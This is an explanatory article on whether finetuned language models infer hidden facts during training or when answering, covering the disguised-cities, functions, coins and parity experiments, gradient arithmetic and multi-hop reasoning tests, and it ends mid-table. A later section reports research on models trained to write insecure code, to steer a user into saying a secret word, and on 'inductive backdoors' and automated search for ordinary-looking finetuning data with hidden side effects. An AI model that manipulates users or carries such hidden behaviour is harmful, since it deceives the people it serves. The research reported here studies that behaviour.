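# Whether finetuned language models learn hidden facts during training or infer them when asked, and how to tell

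## The question and the terms it needs

Inductive out-of-context reasoning is the ability of a large language model to state or use a fact that no single training document contains. The evidence for the fact is spread across many documents, each with a small piece. At test time, the model sees none of this evidence and is not allowed to write out any reasoning, yet it can sometimes state the fact. Researchers disagree about when the model infers the fact, and some doubt that "infers" is the right word.

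The question arises in *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024), where the researchers replaced the names of five well-known cities with codes such as "City 50337". They trained GPT-3.5, an OpenAI chat model, on documents that each gave one distance or compass direction, for example that City 50337 is 11,800 kilometres from Santiago or that it is north of Kinshasa. A short instruction at the top of every document explained that the codes stood for real cities, but no document revealed which. When later asked which city had the code 50337, the model could answer Paris. Averaged over the five cities, it named the right one 56% of the time.

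Producing the answer "Paris" requires information from several documents. The distance from Santiago only places the city somewhere on a circle around Santiago. A distance from another place gives a second circle, which generally crosses the first at two points, and a third distance usually decides between them. The researchers also added a random error of up to 200 kilometres to each distance and rounded the result, so each circle is a band. They used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that a nearby city would not reveal the answer.

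### Weights, forward passes and gradient updates

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Its weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that determine how it computes those probabilities from the text. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to next-token prediction, with the weights fixed. During this pass, the network computes intermediate numbers called activations, which depend on the prompt and last only while the model processes it.

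Training changes the weights. Suppose the document begins "The geodesic distance between Santiago and City 50337 in kilometers is" and continues "11,800". The network makes its prediction, and the training program computes a loss, ℓ, which is large when the model gave the true continuation a low probability. The program then works out the gradient of the loss, ∇ℓ, which records how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and moves all the weights W a short step in the direction that lowers it:

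W_new = W_old − η ∇ℓ(W_old)

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. Each step, called a gradient update, changes the weights slightly to make the training examples just seen more probable. Finetuning is further training of an already trained model on a chosen dataset, through many gradient updates. In the city experiment, the dataset held 25,225 documents, about 5,000 for each disguised city, and the model went through them once in batches of 32, or roughly 790 updates. Some researchers finetune with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small low-rank addition to them.

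A researcher can also put the same documents in the prompt, pasting in a hundred of the distances and asking the question underneath. This is in-context learning, the use of examples in the prompt with no change to the weights. A prompt with k examples is a k-shot prompt. A comparison between finetuning and prompting is data-matched if the finetuned model and the prompted model receive the same examples. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes in-context learning as a case where the model appears to learn new tasks without gradient updates.

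A forward pass can imitate a gradient update. *Rethinking Zero-Shot Time Series Classification* (2026) proves this for a simple case, in which a network with a suitable attention block (the component that lets one part of the input draw on another) can take labelled examples as input and output exactly the predictions that a linear classifier would make after one step of gradient descent on them. This happens in the activations and leaves the weights unchanged, so it does not count as a gradient update in the sense used here. A model's weights are ordinarily fixed while it answers, as GPT-3.5's were for the questions about cities, but in test-time training, which *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) develops, the model does update its weights as it processes the prompt.

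### The formal setup

Treutlein and colleagues describe their experiments using a latent z and two processes, φ_T and φ_E. The latent is the hidden fact or rule that determines the training data, here the identity of City 50337, and is drawn from a set Z of possible values. φ_T turns z into training documents d₁, d₂, …, dₙ. For a distance document, φ_T picks a known city, computes its distance from Paris, adds the random error, rounds the figure and chooses a phrasing. φ_E turns the same z into a set of test questions Q.

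The questions must differ in form from the documents, and a model must be able to do well on them only by learning z from the documents. The questions also require knowledge from the original training. For example, answering "What is a common food in City 50337?" requires knowing something about French cooking, which a model can't learn from distances. At test time, the prompt contains none of the documents.

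A reflection question asks for the latent itself. In another task from the same paper, the documents give single input-output pairs of an unnamed function, such as f(19) = 6, and the reflection question is "What function does f compute?" The correct answer is division by 3, rounded down. Finetuning included no reflection questions, so the model could not have learned from the documents how to answer one.

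Paris is a reasonable guess for any unnamed city, so the researchers used a shuffled baseline for the free-form questions. It measures how often the model gives one name's correct answer when asked the same kind of question about a different name. If the model answers "Paris" for the code that stands for Tokyo as readily as for City 50337, its correct answers about City 50337 are not evidence that it has identified the city. With 19 functions, a model that always replied with one of the 19 valid definitions would score 1 in 19 on this baseline, so only a higher score on questions with the correct names suggests that it has connected the right rule to the right name.

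### Where the inference could happen

The phrase "out-of-context" comes from Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, then defined out-of-context reasoning as the ability to recall facts from training and use them at test time, even when the prompt does not directly concern them. In one of their experiments, a model was trained on separate documents saying that the company Latent AI makes a chatbot named Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. They tested whether the model would reply in German as Latent AI's chatbot when the prompt mentioned neither German nor Pangolin. The documents state both facts outright, and the definition involves recalling facts at test time, so under this definition at least part of the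 reasoning happens when the model answers.

Owain Evans, a co-author of both *Taken out of context* and *Connecting the Dots*, has since given a looser definition in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026). A model reasons out of context when it reaches a conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning and the reasoning does not appear in the context window, the text available to the model as it answers. The reasoning could happen in the forward pass or during training. His first example asks who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that first writes "Taylor Swift was born in 1989" reasons in context, while one that immediately answers "Camilo José Cela" has presumably combined two separate facts inside its forward pass. Evans is more tentative about the inductive cases, saying that for some of them, part of the reasoning may happen during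 training, while the model finds a compressed way to represent its data.

For the disguised cities, then, there are four places where "City 50337 is Paris" might emerge from the distances.

| Where the inference happens | Where the distances are at that moment | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | In the prompt, or in text that the model writes from memory | No |
| A forward pass over examples in the prompt | In the prompt | No |
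| A forward pass over memorised examples | In the weights | No |
| The series of gradient updates | In the training batches, a few at a time | Yes |

The model has to answer immediately and the prompt contains no examples, so it can't reason in writing or infer the latent from examples in the prompt. That leaves the last two rows. In answer-time inference, the model works out the latent during the forward pass that answers the question, using training examples stored in its weights. In training-time inference, the latent emerges over the gradient updates, and the weights store the result.

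The claim that a model "inferred the city in a single forward pass" is therefore ambiguous, because it could describe a model with the distances in its prompt or one that has memorised them. If the distances are in the prompt, the model has access to all of them from its first layer onwards. A model that has memorised them receives only a code name and a question, so it has to retrieve the relevant distances before it can combine them, all within a fixed number of layers. A model might succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the other. Treutlein and colleagues nonetheless treat poor performance on prompted examples as a sign that models are unlikely to infer latents from memorised ones. How well the evidence supports that conclusion depends on how similar the two tasks are.

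An account of training and an account of answering can also both be true. Krasheninnikov and colleagues finetuned a model on definitions that tied made-up aliases to famous people, with one random tag on the reliable definitions and another on the unreliable ones. In later finetuning, the model absorbed new definitions more fully if they had the reliable tag. One possible explanation was that training updates on reliable-looking definitions might also push the answers to related questions in the right direction. Another was that the model might have learned which stored definitions to draw on when it answers. They called these hypotheses "not mutually exclusive", since the first concerns why training would produce the behaviour and the second concerns how the weights implement it.

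### A gradient calculation with one weight

A model with a single weight is enough to show how a series of mechanical changes to weights could amount to inference.

Let the model predict the flips of one coin, and let its only weight be a number t. It gives heads the probability

p = sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

which is 0.5 when t is 0 and approaches 1 as t grows. Write y = 1 for a flip that lands heads and y = 0 for tails. The usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened:

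ℓ = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The slope of the sigmoid is dp/dt = p(1 − p). For heads, the loss therefore changes with t at the rate −(1/p) × p(1 − p) = p − 1. For tails the rate is p. One expression, p − y, covers both cases. A gradient update moves t the opposite way:

t_new = t_old + η(y − p)

Each flip moves the weight t in proportion to the gap between what happened and what the model predicted. If t starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1, the model gives heads a probability p of 0.5. When the coin lands heads, t rises by 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) to 0.05, which makes p about 0.5125. If tails comes next, t falls by 0.1 × 0.5125 to −0.00125, almost where it began.

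Over many flips p settles near the observed share of heads. To see why, add up all the updates. After n flips with H heads,

t_n − t_0 = η × (H − sum of the model's predictions)

and dividing by ηn gives

H/n − average prediction = (t_n − t_0) / (ηn)

The left side is the gap between the share of heads and the model's average prediction. On the right, t stays bounded, because once p exceeds the share of heads the average flip pushes t back down. Since n keeps growing, the gap shrinks towards zero. For a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, t ends up near 1.39, the value at which p is 0.8, and after 1,500 flips the gap is about 0.009. With a constant rate, p keeps fluctuating. At a rate of 0.1 it typically strays about 0.04 either side of 0.8, and at a smaller rate it strays less.

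By then t holds only a summary of the flips, so someone who inspected it could estimate how often the coin lands heads but could not recover the sequence. In this simplest form of training-time inference, information about the coin's bias built up across all the updates, and no single update contained it.

The same difference between observed and predicted appears in larger networks. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (2025) derives gradients for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. These gradients contain terms that subtract the probability the model gave an answer from 1 if the answer is correct and from 0 if it is not. The coin calculation proves only that gradient updates can infer a latent, not that they did so for City 50337. A language model has billions of weights, while the coin predictor has one, so it also has room to store individual examples. Real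 models do not follow the coin rule closely either. When Treutlein and colleagues finetuned GPT models on single flips of a coin with a 0.8 chance of heads, using 1,500 documents per coin, every model ended up giving heads a probability above 0.9. The researchers do not know why, but suggest either an after-effect of the models' earlier training on human feedback or some undisclosed feature of OpenAI's finetuning service.

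The one-weight model predicts flips well but cannot answer a reflection question, because nothing connects t to the words "this coin favours heads". A finetuned language model can sometimes answer one, so whatever finetuning changes in its weights must connect to what the model could already express.

### Three views

On the first view, the model inferred during training that City 50337 is Paris and stored this in its weights, so it only has to retrieve the fact when asked. On the second, finetuning stored the distances themselves, and the model recalls enough of them to infer Paris during the forward pass that answers the question. On the third, the model already had a concept of Paris, and finetuning only linked the name "City 50337" to it.

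The first and third views can both be partly true. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, propose that the original model already represents the latent concept and that finetuning pushes the model's activations towards it by learning something close to a steering vector, a fixed vector added to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. But something still had to single out Paris from the other cities the model knows. If the gradient updates did that, by strengthening whichever link best predicted thousands of distances, then they performed an inference, although over concepts the model already had. The two views differ over a latent for which the model has no ready concept, because the updates could build one on the first view but would have nothing to attach the name to on the third.

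## First view: the hidden fact is learned during training

*Connecting the Dots*, by Treutlein and colleagues, concludes that models "likely learn latent values during finetuning". The researchers argued by elimination, without looking inside the models. GPT-3.5 did worse on every task with up to 200 training examples in its prompt than it did after finetuning, so it seemed unlikely to do better if it first had to recall the examples and then infer the fact from them.

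A defender of this view can add two arguments. First, a model that has stored "City 50337 is Paris" needs only one or two further steps to name the country or a local dish, while a model that starts from memorised distances must first identify the city and then take the same steps in the same forward pass. Second, a model that has stored this fact can predict all of the city's distances from ordinary geography, so learning a single association lowers the training loss on thousands of documents at once.

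The 2024 experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and, for one task, Meta's open-weight Llama 3 models. Much stronger models have since replaced all three, so the failures are weak evidence about what current systems can do.

### Five tasks and a baseline

The five tasks hide different kinds of fact and spread the evidence in different ways.

| Task | Latent | One training document | Documents per finetuned model | Finetuned models |
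|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | The city behind each of five codes | One distance or compass direction | 25,225 | 10 GPT-3.5, 5 GPT-4 |
| Functions | The rule behind each of 19 names | The output of one line of code that calls named functions | 96,000 | 10 GPT-3.5 |
| Mixture of Functions | Which two of five rules generate the data | Three input-output pairs from one unnamed rule | 6,000 | 20 GPT-3.5, 10 GPT-4 |
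| Coins | The bias of each of four coins | The result of one flip | 6,000, each seen four times | 24 GPT-3.5, 8 GPT-4 |
| Parity Learning | The value, 0 or 1, of each of eight variables | Whether a sum of four to six variables is odd or even | 32,000 for GPT models, 384,000 for Llama 3 | 10 GPT-3.5, 5 GPT-4, 10 each of Llama 3 8B and 70B |

For most questions, the researchers measured the probability that the model gave to the correct answer and compared it with the shuffled baseline. If name i stands for latent zᵢ, the two quantities are

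score = P(zᵢ | question about name i)

baseline = average, over other names j, of P(zᵢ | the same question about name j)

The gap between them measures how much the name itself affects the answer.

The shuffled baseline controls for general habits learned in finetuning, such as answering instead of refusing and naming famous cities, because the same finetuned model answers both questions. A comparison with the model before finetuning would not control for these habits. That model has never seen the code "City 50337" and usually declines to say what it stands for, so a finetuned model with only these habits would easily score higher. The researchers did use the model before finetuning as the baseline for multiple-choice questions about cities, where refusals are less of a problem.

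Other questions needed different comparisons. The test of whether a model could recognise a biased coin compared how often it called biased coins biased with how often it called fair coins biased, so a model that called every coin biased would get no credit.

Even a score well above the shuffled baseline is little evidence of when the model inferred the city, because a model that recalled its training examples and worked out the city when asked would also give different answers for different names.

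### Cities and functions

In Locations, each disguised city had 5,045 documents. Of these, 5,000 covered its distance and direction relative to 500 known cities, with five phrasings of each question. The remaining 45 compared the disguised cities with one another or with themselves.

After finetuning, GPT-3.5 estimated distances from City 50337 to faraway cities that were absent from the training documents. Its average error was 283 kilometres, which is fairly small given that the training distances were off by up to 200 kilometres. The model can't have memorised these distances, so it must have either encoded roughly where City 50337 was or interpolated from the training distances to cities near the one in the question.

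The 56% success rate at naming the city came from free-form questions. In multiple-choice questions, the models could also pick out Paris from a list with Marseille, Lyon, Toulouse and Nice. Another question asked them to choose a common food, which takes an extra step from the place to its cuisine. Given five options, with the wrong ones from neighbouring countries, they gave the correct dish an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for a blind guess.

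The models did worse on places less than 2,000 kilometres from the disguised city. The training data covered only places farther away, apart from a few documents that compared a disguised city with itself, and the researchers suspect the models had trouble producing distances outside the range they were trained on. The models also struggled with less famous cities. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even after the researchers added distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell London from Paris but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. The researchers chose five very well-known cities for this reason, so the 56% comes from a favourable case.

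The 19 rules in Functions were simple operations on whole numbers, such as adding 14 or taking the remainder after division by 2. Each had a random six-letter name. About half of the 96,000 documents gave a single input and output, or about 13 examples for each pairing of function and input. The rest combined functions, for instance by applying one to the result of another, but used only eight of the 19. The other 11 appeared only in plain input-output pairs. Nine of those 11 return numbers rather than true or false, and the researchers used them to test whether a model could combine functions that were never combined in training.

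The finetuned models could write correct Python definitions for most of the simple functions, though they struggled with rules that both multiplied and added. They could also find an input that produces a given output, such as −76, although every training document had presented the input first. Models often fail to reverse arbitrary facts, a weakness known as the reversal curse. The finetuned models were worse at combining functions. On those nine functions, they beat the baseline by 6% when they applied one function after another and by 20% when they added or subtracted two outputs. These were also the only tests in the paper that resembled documents from finetuning.

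The models may have seen these rules, with examples, many times before. To check, Treutlein and colleagues finetuned models on a second set of 20 functions that added or subtracted constants of up to about 1,000. The models could still define functions such as x + 883, which are much rarer in ordinary text. This result is stronger evidence against recall of a well-known example than against reuse of a known concept, because addition is already familiar to the models.

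Success varied greatly between rules that look equally easy. The models defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but showed no sign of being able to define x + 5. For x + 5 they often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3, so they seem to have learned that the function adds a small number without being able to state which. The researchers don't know why the two functions differ, and they warn that results for any single function are noisy. Some of the variation came from the names the functions happened to have. A model asked about a function whose name began with "py" sometimes replied with the kind of text that Python prints for a function object.

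### Mixtures, coins and parities

One explanation for these successes is that the models rely heavily on the name. A code such as "City 50337" gives training something to attach information to and signals that there is something to identify. The Mixture of Functions task removes the name. The researchers finetuned each model on data from two of five rules (x + 5, x − 1, 3x, x mod 2, and x / 2 rounded down), and the documents didn't indicate how many rules there were. They then gave the model a prompt in the training format with the outputs blanked out and asked which of the five rules could have produced those outputs. An answer counted only if it contained both correct rules and no others.

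Models performed poorly on this question but still beat the baseline. They could also beat it when asked how many functions there were, so a name helps but isn't essential.

However, this task requires less combining of documents than the others, because three pairs in a single document, such as 76 → 75, 45 → 44 and −19 → −20, are enough to identify x − 1. That document lacks only the other rule.

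In each run of the Coins task, two coins were fair, one favoured heads and one favoured tails. The two biased coins landed on their favoured side with the same probability, which was 0.7 for half of the models and 0.8 for the other half. When asked which of these two values a coin had, every model preferred 0.8. But the models trained on 0.8 preferred it more strongly, and the researchers could use this difference to correctly classify 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models. Telling the two biases apart with 90% reliability takes at least 122 flips, so the models' answers must reflect a large number of documents.

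Of the five tasks, this one gives the most direct evidence for training-time inference because of how the data encode the bias. There were only 120 distinct documents, made from 15 question formats, four coins and two outcomes. Both outcomes appeared for every coin in every format, so the bias was present only in how often each document occurred. For a coin with a 0.8 chance of heads, the heads version appeared four times as often as the tails version. A memory of which documents existed, without their frequencies, would contain no information about the bias. The gradient updates must therefore have accumulated the frequencies, much as they did for the one-weight coin predictor. It is still an open question whether the updates also produced something like the statement "this coin favours heads", or whether the forward pass derives it from the stored tendency to predict heads.

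The models were not good at stating what they had learned. GPT-3.5 could usually say which side a coin favoured but failed to distinguish biased coins from fair ones, while GPT-4 did well on both. When predicting flips, models trained on a coin with a true probability of 0.7 gave it about 0.82 on average, and those trained on a 0.8 coin gave it about 0.97. The two groups of models therefore differed more than the coins did, which may have made the models easier to classify. The researchers also scored the stated biases against these exaggerated values instead of the true ones. This made GPT-4's free-form answers look better and GPT-3.5's look worse, so the researchers could not tell whether the models had trouble learning the bias or reporting it.

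In Parity Learning, half of the eight variables were 1 and the rest were 0. Each document reported whether the sum of four, five or six of them was odd or even. Computer scientists consider parity hard to learn, partly because changing one variable always flips the answer. After finetuning, GPT-3.5 assigned an average probability of 80% to the correct value when asked directly for a variable, in Python or in English. It could also use the values in other tasks, such as dividing a variable by 3 or deciding which branch of a program would run. For some of these tasks, the researchers put worked examples with other variables in the prompt, because finetuning had made the models likely to answer every question with 0 or 1.

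The 80% is weaker evidence of combining documents than it first appears. The researchers drew the variables with replacement, so one could appear twice in the same sum, and two copies of a variable never affect whether a sum is odd. A document that gives the parity of A + B + B + C + C is therefore enough to reveal A. Counting the possible draws shows that about 18% of the five-variable sums reduce to one variable in this way. If the three lengths were equally common, roughly 1,900 of the 32,000 documents were of this kind. A model could have learned much from them, although no document states the value of A outright.

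### Bigger models and different starting points

GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them. They left out Functions because of the cost. Both models had the same training documents and settings, and the researchers had chosen the settings using only GPT-3.5. In Locations, part of GPT-4's advantage came from learning the training task better: its error in predicting distances was about 180 kilometres, compared with about 280 for GPT-3.5. On the other three tasks, GPT-4 was no better at predicting new documents of the training kind, but it was better at answering questions about the hidden fact. Its advantage on those tasks seems to come from making better use of what it had learned.

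This comparison does little to separate the first two views. A stronger model might learn the hidden fact in a more usable form during training, or do more of the inference in the forward pass that answers the question. OpenAI may also have built and finetuned the two models differently, so Treutlein and colleagues treat the comparison as suggestive.

The Llama 3 results are less consistent. The 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter models both beat the baseline after LoRA finetuning on the parity task, but the smaller model did better on reflection questions, while the larger did better when it had to use a variable's value inside a piece of text or a conditional statement. The larger model should have done better on both if bigger models simply learned latents better.

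The state of the model before finetuning also matters. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, repeated versions of Functions and Locations on copies of the open model OLMo3 saved at different points during its original training. The ability to name the function or city after finetuning appeared and disappeared between these copies, even though scores on common benchmarks stayed stable. Wen and colleagues conjecture that the representations this kind of generalisation relies on may break and recover during the original training. If so, the finetuning documents alone can't explain success, and on the first view, the model learns the hidden fact during finetuning only if it starts with suitable representations.

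### Why gradient descent might prefer the general solution

A large model could memorise thousands of distances separately, which would also lower the training loss. The first view therefore needs an explanation of why the model would learn a shared latent instead. *Generalization or Hallucination?*, by Huang, Zhu and colleagues, offers an explanation for a simpler task and a very small transformer.

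Each person in the task has a fact, such as living in Paris, and an implication, such as speaking French. The training data include everyone's fact but only some people's implications. For example, the data might show that Alice and Bob both live in Paris and that Alice speaks French, but leave out Bob's language. The test is whether the model predicts that Bob also speaks French.

The transformer has one attention layer. Its value matrix W_V and output matrix W_O affect the prediction only through their product, W = W_O W_Vᵀ, which determines how the words it attends to contribute. Huang and colleagues trained one version with the two matrices separate and another with W as a single matrix. With large enough matrices, both versions can represent the same predictions. In one experiment, the training data covered 80 people in 20 groups of four and gave the implication for one person per group.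 Both versions fitted this data perfectly, but only the version with two matrices predicted the missing implications.

The difference comes from which solution gradient descent reaches among those that fit the data. As training continues, the weights keep growing, but their direction tends towards a solution that separates correct answers from incorrect ones while keeping a certain measure of size small. With a single matrix, this measure is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. With two matrices, it is the nuclear norm of their product, the sum of the product's singular values. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its independent directions, so a matrix that repeats one pattern throughout has only one nonzero singular value.

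A two-by-two example shows why the choice of norm matters. Let the weights that link Alice and Bob to Paris and French be

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 |
| French | 1 | x |

The training data fix three of the entries and say nothing about x. The square of the Frobenius norm is 3 + x², which is smallest when x is 0. Under this norm, Bob gets no link to French. For the nuclear norm, call the two singular values σ₁ and σ₂. Their squares add up to 3 + x², and their product is the absolute value of the determinant, |x − 1|. Therefore

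(σ₁ + σ₂)² = 3 + x² + 2|x − 1|

This equals 5 when x is 0 and reaches its minimum of 4 when x is 1. The nuclear norm is smallest when Bob's column matches Alice's, so minimising it fills in the missing link. Training two matrices leads to a product with a small nuclear norm because gradient descent keeps the entries of both matrices small. For a given product, the smallest possible value of half the sum of their squared entries is the product's nuclear norm.

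The theorem itself concerns margins, the amount by which the model's score for the correct answer exceeds its score for a wrong one. If m_train people in each group have a stated implication and m_test do not, the two-matrix solution gives each missing implication a margin of at least

min(√(m_train / m_test), 1)

The margin over other implications is about 0.58 when the data state the implication for one person and omit it for three, as in the experiment. It is above zero whenever the data state the implication for even one person per group. For the single matrix, the margin is exactly zero, so the model gives French the same score as any other language for Bob.

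The proof holds for one layer of simplified attention whose attention weights stay fixed. For the two-matrix version, it shows only that training approaches a point that satisfies the standard conditions for an optimum, which may not be the best solution. The task is also easier than the one in Locations. Alice's documents show both halves of the rule, and the model only has to extend it to Bob, whereas in Locations it has to combine several noisy clues to find a value that no document mentions. The analysis makes it plausible that gradient descent favours shared structure over separate memories, but does not establish that gradient descent located Paris. LoRA also trains a product of two matrices, so it may have a similar preference, but the theorem does not cover LoRA finetuning of a large model.

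Models can also learn a false rule if the training documents follow it consistently. Huang and colleagues finetuned five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on real and invented rules, including one that paired cities with the wrong languages. They ranked the possible answers by probability, with 0 as the top rank. The expected answer had an average rank between 0.00 and 0.13 for real pairings of city and language, and between 0.19 (Gemma 2) and 4.55 (Qwen 2) for wrong ones. The models extended the false rules to new people too, though less reliably, presumably because the rules conflicted with what they already knew.

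### Models that describe their own training

In *Tell me about yourself* (January 2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues moved from hidden facts about the world to hidden facts about the model itself. They finetuned models on choices that always took the risky option. According to Wang and colleagues, such a model could later say "I am risky". Another model trained on insecure code, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that it could say "The code I write is insecure". The finetuning data included no such self-descriptions.

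In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) reproduced three of these settings on open models. They trained Gemma 2 9B to prefer gambles to guaranteed rewards, and judged 100% of its answers about its attitude to risk to be accurate. They trained Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B to write code with security flaws, and it reported doing so in 82% of its answers. In the third setting, Gemma 2 27B learned to play a game in which it steers a person into saying a secret word without saying it itself. When asked which word it wanted the user to say, it gave answers consistent with the right word 72% of the time when the word was "ring" and 68% when it was "spring".

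Many of these questions offer only two options, such as "secure" or "insecure", so a model that had become more willing to criticise itself in general might score well. One of the controls makes this explanation unlikely. Bozoukov and colleagues extracted the internal change that produced self-description in a risk-trained model and applied it to questions about code. Only 18% to 22% of the answers counted as self-aware. When they applied the change from a code-trained model to questions about risk, the figure was about 10%. Each kind of training therefore seems to have taught the model something specific.

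*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) classes both self-description and the disguised cities as inductive out-of-context reasoning, but they don't support the first view equally. One distance from Santiago only places City 50337 somewhere on a circle, whereas one sample of insecure code shows the whole trait, so the model has much less to combine across documents. In self-description, unlike in Locations, a model could also learn to take risks and, when asked, estimate what it would choose, without recalling any training example or having stored the statement "I am risky". This is a serious possibility because Binder and colleagues, whose research *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also summarises, found that models predict their own behaviour better than other models do, even when those other models have trained on records of it.

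In December 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues reported a broader effect in *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*. They finetuned a model to give 19th-century names for birds, and it then answered questions unrelated to birds as if it were living in the 19th century. The latent here is the time period. As in the self-description studies, the training examples showed ordinary behaviour and did not explain what they had in common.

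Effects of this sort are now easy to produce. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for finetuning data that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour outside their apparent subject. The search produced 6,575 datasets of about 150 examples each. For a sample of 64 datasets, machine-learning researchers who read the data predicted a resulting behaviour in 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. These datasets show how broadly finetuning can change a model, but they are weaker evidence that models infer hidden facts, because the search rewarded effects that readers would not expect. If the data contain no recognisable evidence for a behaviour, it is hard to say the model inferred anything from them.

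In other cases, the expected trait did not appear. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, finetuned two copies of Qwen2.5-32B to name favourite sports teams. He trained one copy on 99 examples with teams from the American South and the other on 98 examples with teams from coastal states. Terry predicted that the Southern copy would become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal. He tested this with nine questions, fixed in advance, on subjects such as abortion, immigration and the two main parties, each to be answered with a rating from 0 to 9.

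Both copies moved well away from the original model, but in similar ways. Both supported gun rights more strongly than before, and both supported abortion. Comparing the Southern copy only with the original model would have suggested that it had acquired political views from its teams. Comparing the two copies with each other, which serves the same purpose as the shuffled baseline, leaves much less evidence for this. Terry suggests that the models may simply have learned to express opinions, or that finetuning may have made them less coherent. Some of their justifications for a rating contradicted it or made no sense.

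The result counts against easy generalisation from small datasets, but it doesn't show which step failed. Terry's prediction required a model to recognise the region the teams came from and then adopt the politics associated with it, and he tested only the politics. A reflection question about what the favourite teams had in common would have shown whether the models had learned the region.

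## Second view: the model recalls training examples and infers the fact when asked

Finetuning on the city documents rewarded GPT-3.5 for predicting distances and directions, never for naming a city, so the simplest thing it could have learned is the distances. The model saw each distance in five phrasings, which helps a model memorise the fact rather than a single sentence. On the second view, the weights hold these distances, or fragments of them, and the model does not identify Paris until it is answering.

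With this view, we don't need to explain why gradient descent would produce one shared latent rather than thousands of separate memories. The view also fits the model's fairly accurate estimates for faraway cities that were missing from the training documents, since those estimates could come from interpolation. However, recalling the examples and inferring the fact from them is a lot for the model to do in a single forward pass.

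### What one forward pass would have to do

Suppose the question is "Which city is City 50337?" and the model must answer immediately. The network first has to combine the code's tokens into one representation and use it to retrieve several stored distances. During finetuning, the prompt supplied both the code and a known city, and the model only had to produce the distance. Now the prompt supplies only the code, so the model must retrieve both the known city and the distance, such as "Santiago" and "11,800". It then has to use geography from its original training to work out which places fit each distance, find one that fits them all, and output its name.

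Which distances the model recalls also matters. Santiago is about 11,650 kilometres from Paris and 11,670 from London, so a distance from Santiago with an error of up to 200 kilometres can't distinguish the two cities. Kinshasa is about 6,050 kilometres from Paris and 6,380 from London, so a distance from Kinshasa with the same error usually can.

The network would not have to handle the distances one at a time. Each layer adds its output to a running total of activations, so different parts of a layer could recall different distances in parallel and add support for the cities that fit. If dᵢ is the recalled distance from known city i, the total support for a candidate city c would be

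score(c) = Σᵢ log P(dᵢ | c)

where P(dᵢ | c) is the probability of seeing that distance if the hidden city were c. The model would answer with the highest-scoring city. Fragments would be enough, because even a vague trace such as "far from Santiago" rules out some candidates.

This parallel version is the most plausible form of answer-time inference, but it needs connections from each distance to the cities that fit it. If each finetuning document strengthened a connection from the code to Paris, then the inference happened during finetuning, through the gradient updates. For the model to infer the city when asked, the connections must come from its original training, so it must have been able to get from "11,800 kilometres from Santiago" to a set of cities that includes Paris before finetuning.

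### Evidence that forward passes combine stored facts

Evans's question about Taylor Swift and the Nobel Prize takes two lookups, or hops. The first goes from Swift to her birth year, 1989, and the second from 1989 to that year's literature laureate, Camilo José Cela. Evans thinks models have probably not memorised the answer, so a correct immediate reply suggests that the model can combine stored facts.

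Early evidence for this ability was mixed. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested Meta's LLaMA-2 models on 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". To answer, a model has to identify the singer, Stevie Wonder (the bridge entity), and then recall his mother. To test the first hop, the researchers changed the prompt so that it referred to Stevie Wonder instead of someone else. In about 70% of such cases, the bridge entity's name became more probable in the model's internal layers. To test the second hop, they increased this internal recall directly. About 60% of the time, the model's answer moved closer to the one it gave when the prompt named the bridge entity.

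Both effects appeared together in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. Separately, they appeared in about 70% and 60% of cases, so two unrelated effects would coincide about as often (42%). The rate varied widely between kinds of question, and for up to 23% of kinds, both effects appeared in more than 80% of cases. Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second.

A correct answer can also come from a shortcut. If a training document mentioned both Taylor Swift and Cela, the model could have linked them directly. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together in training.

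The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reduced this risk by combining largely unrelated facts. One question in Greenblatt (2026), *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, is which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. A three-hop question is what year the Oscar winner for best actor was born, for a film released in the year 1900 plus Michael Faraday's age at death. Faraday died at 75, and the best actor for 1975 was Jack Nicholson, who was born in 1937. A model that always gave the most common answer would score below 5%.

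Greenblatt required models to answer immediately. In some tests he added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question as filler.

| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

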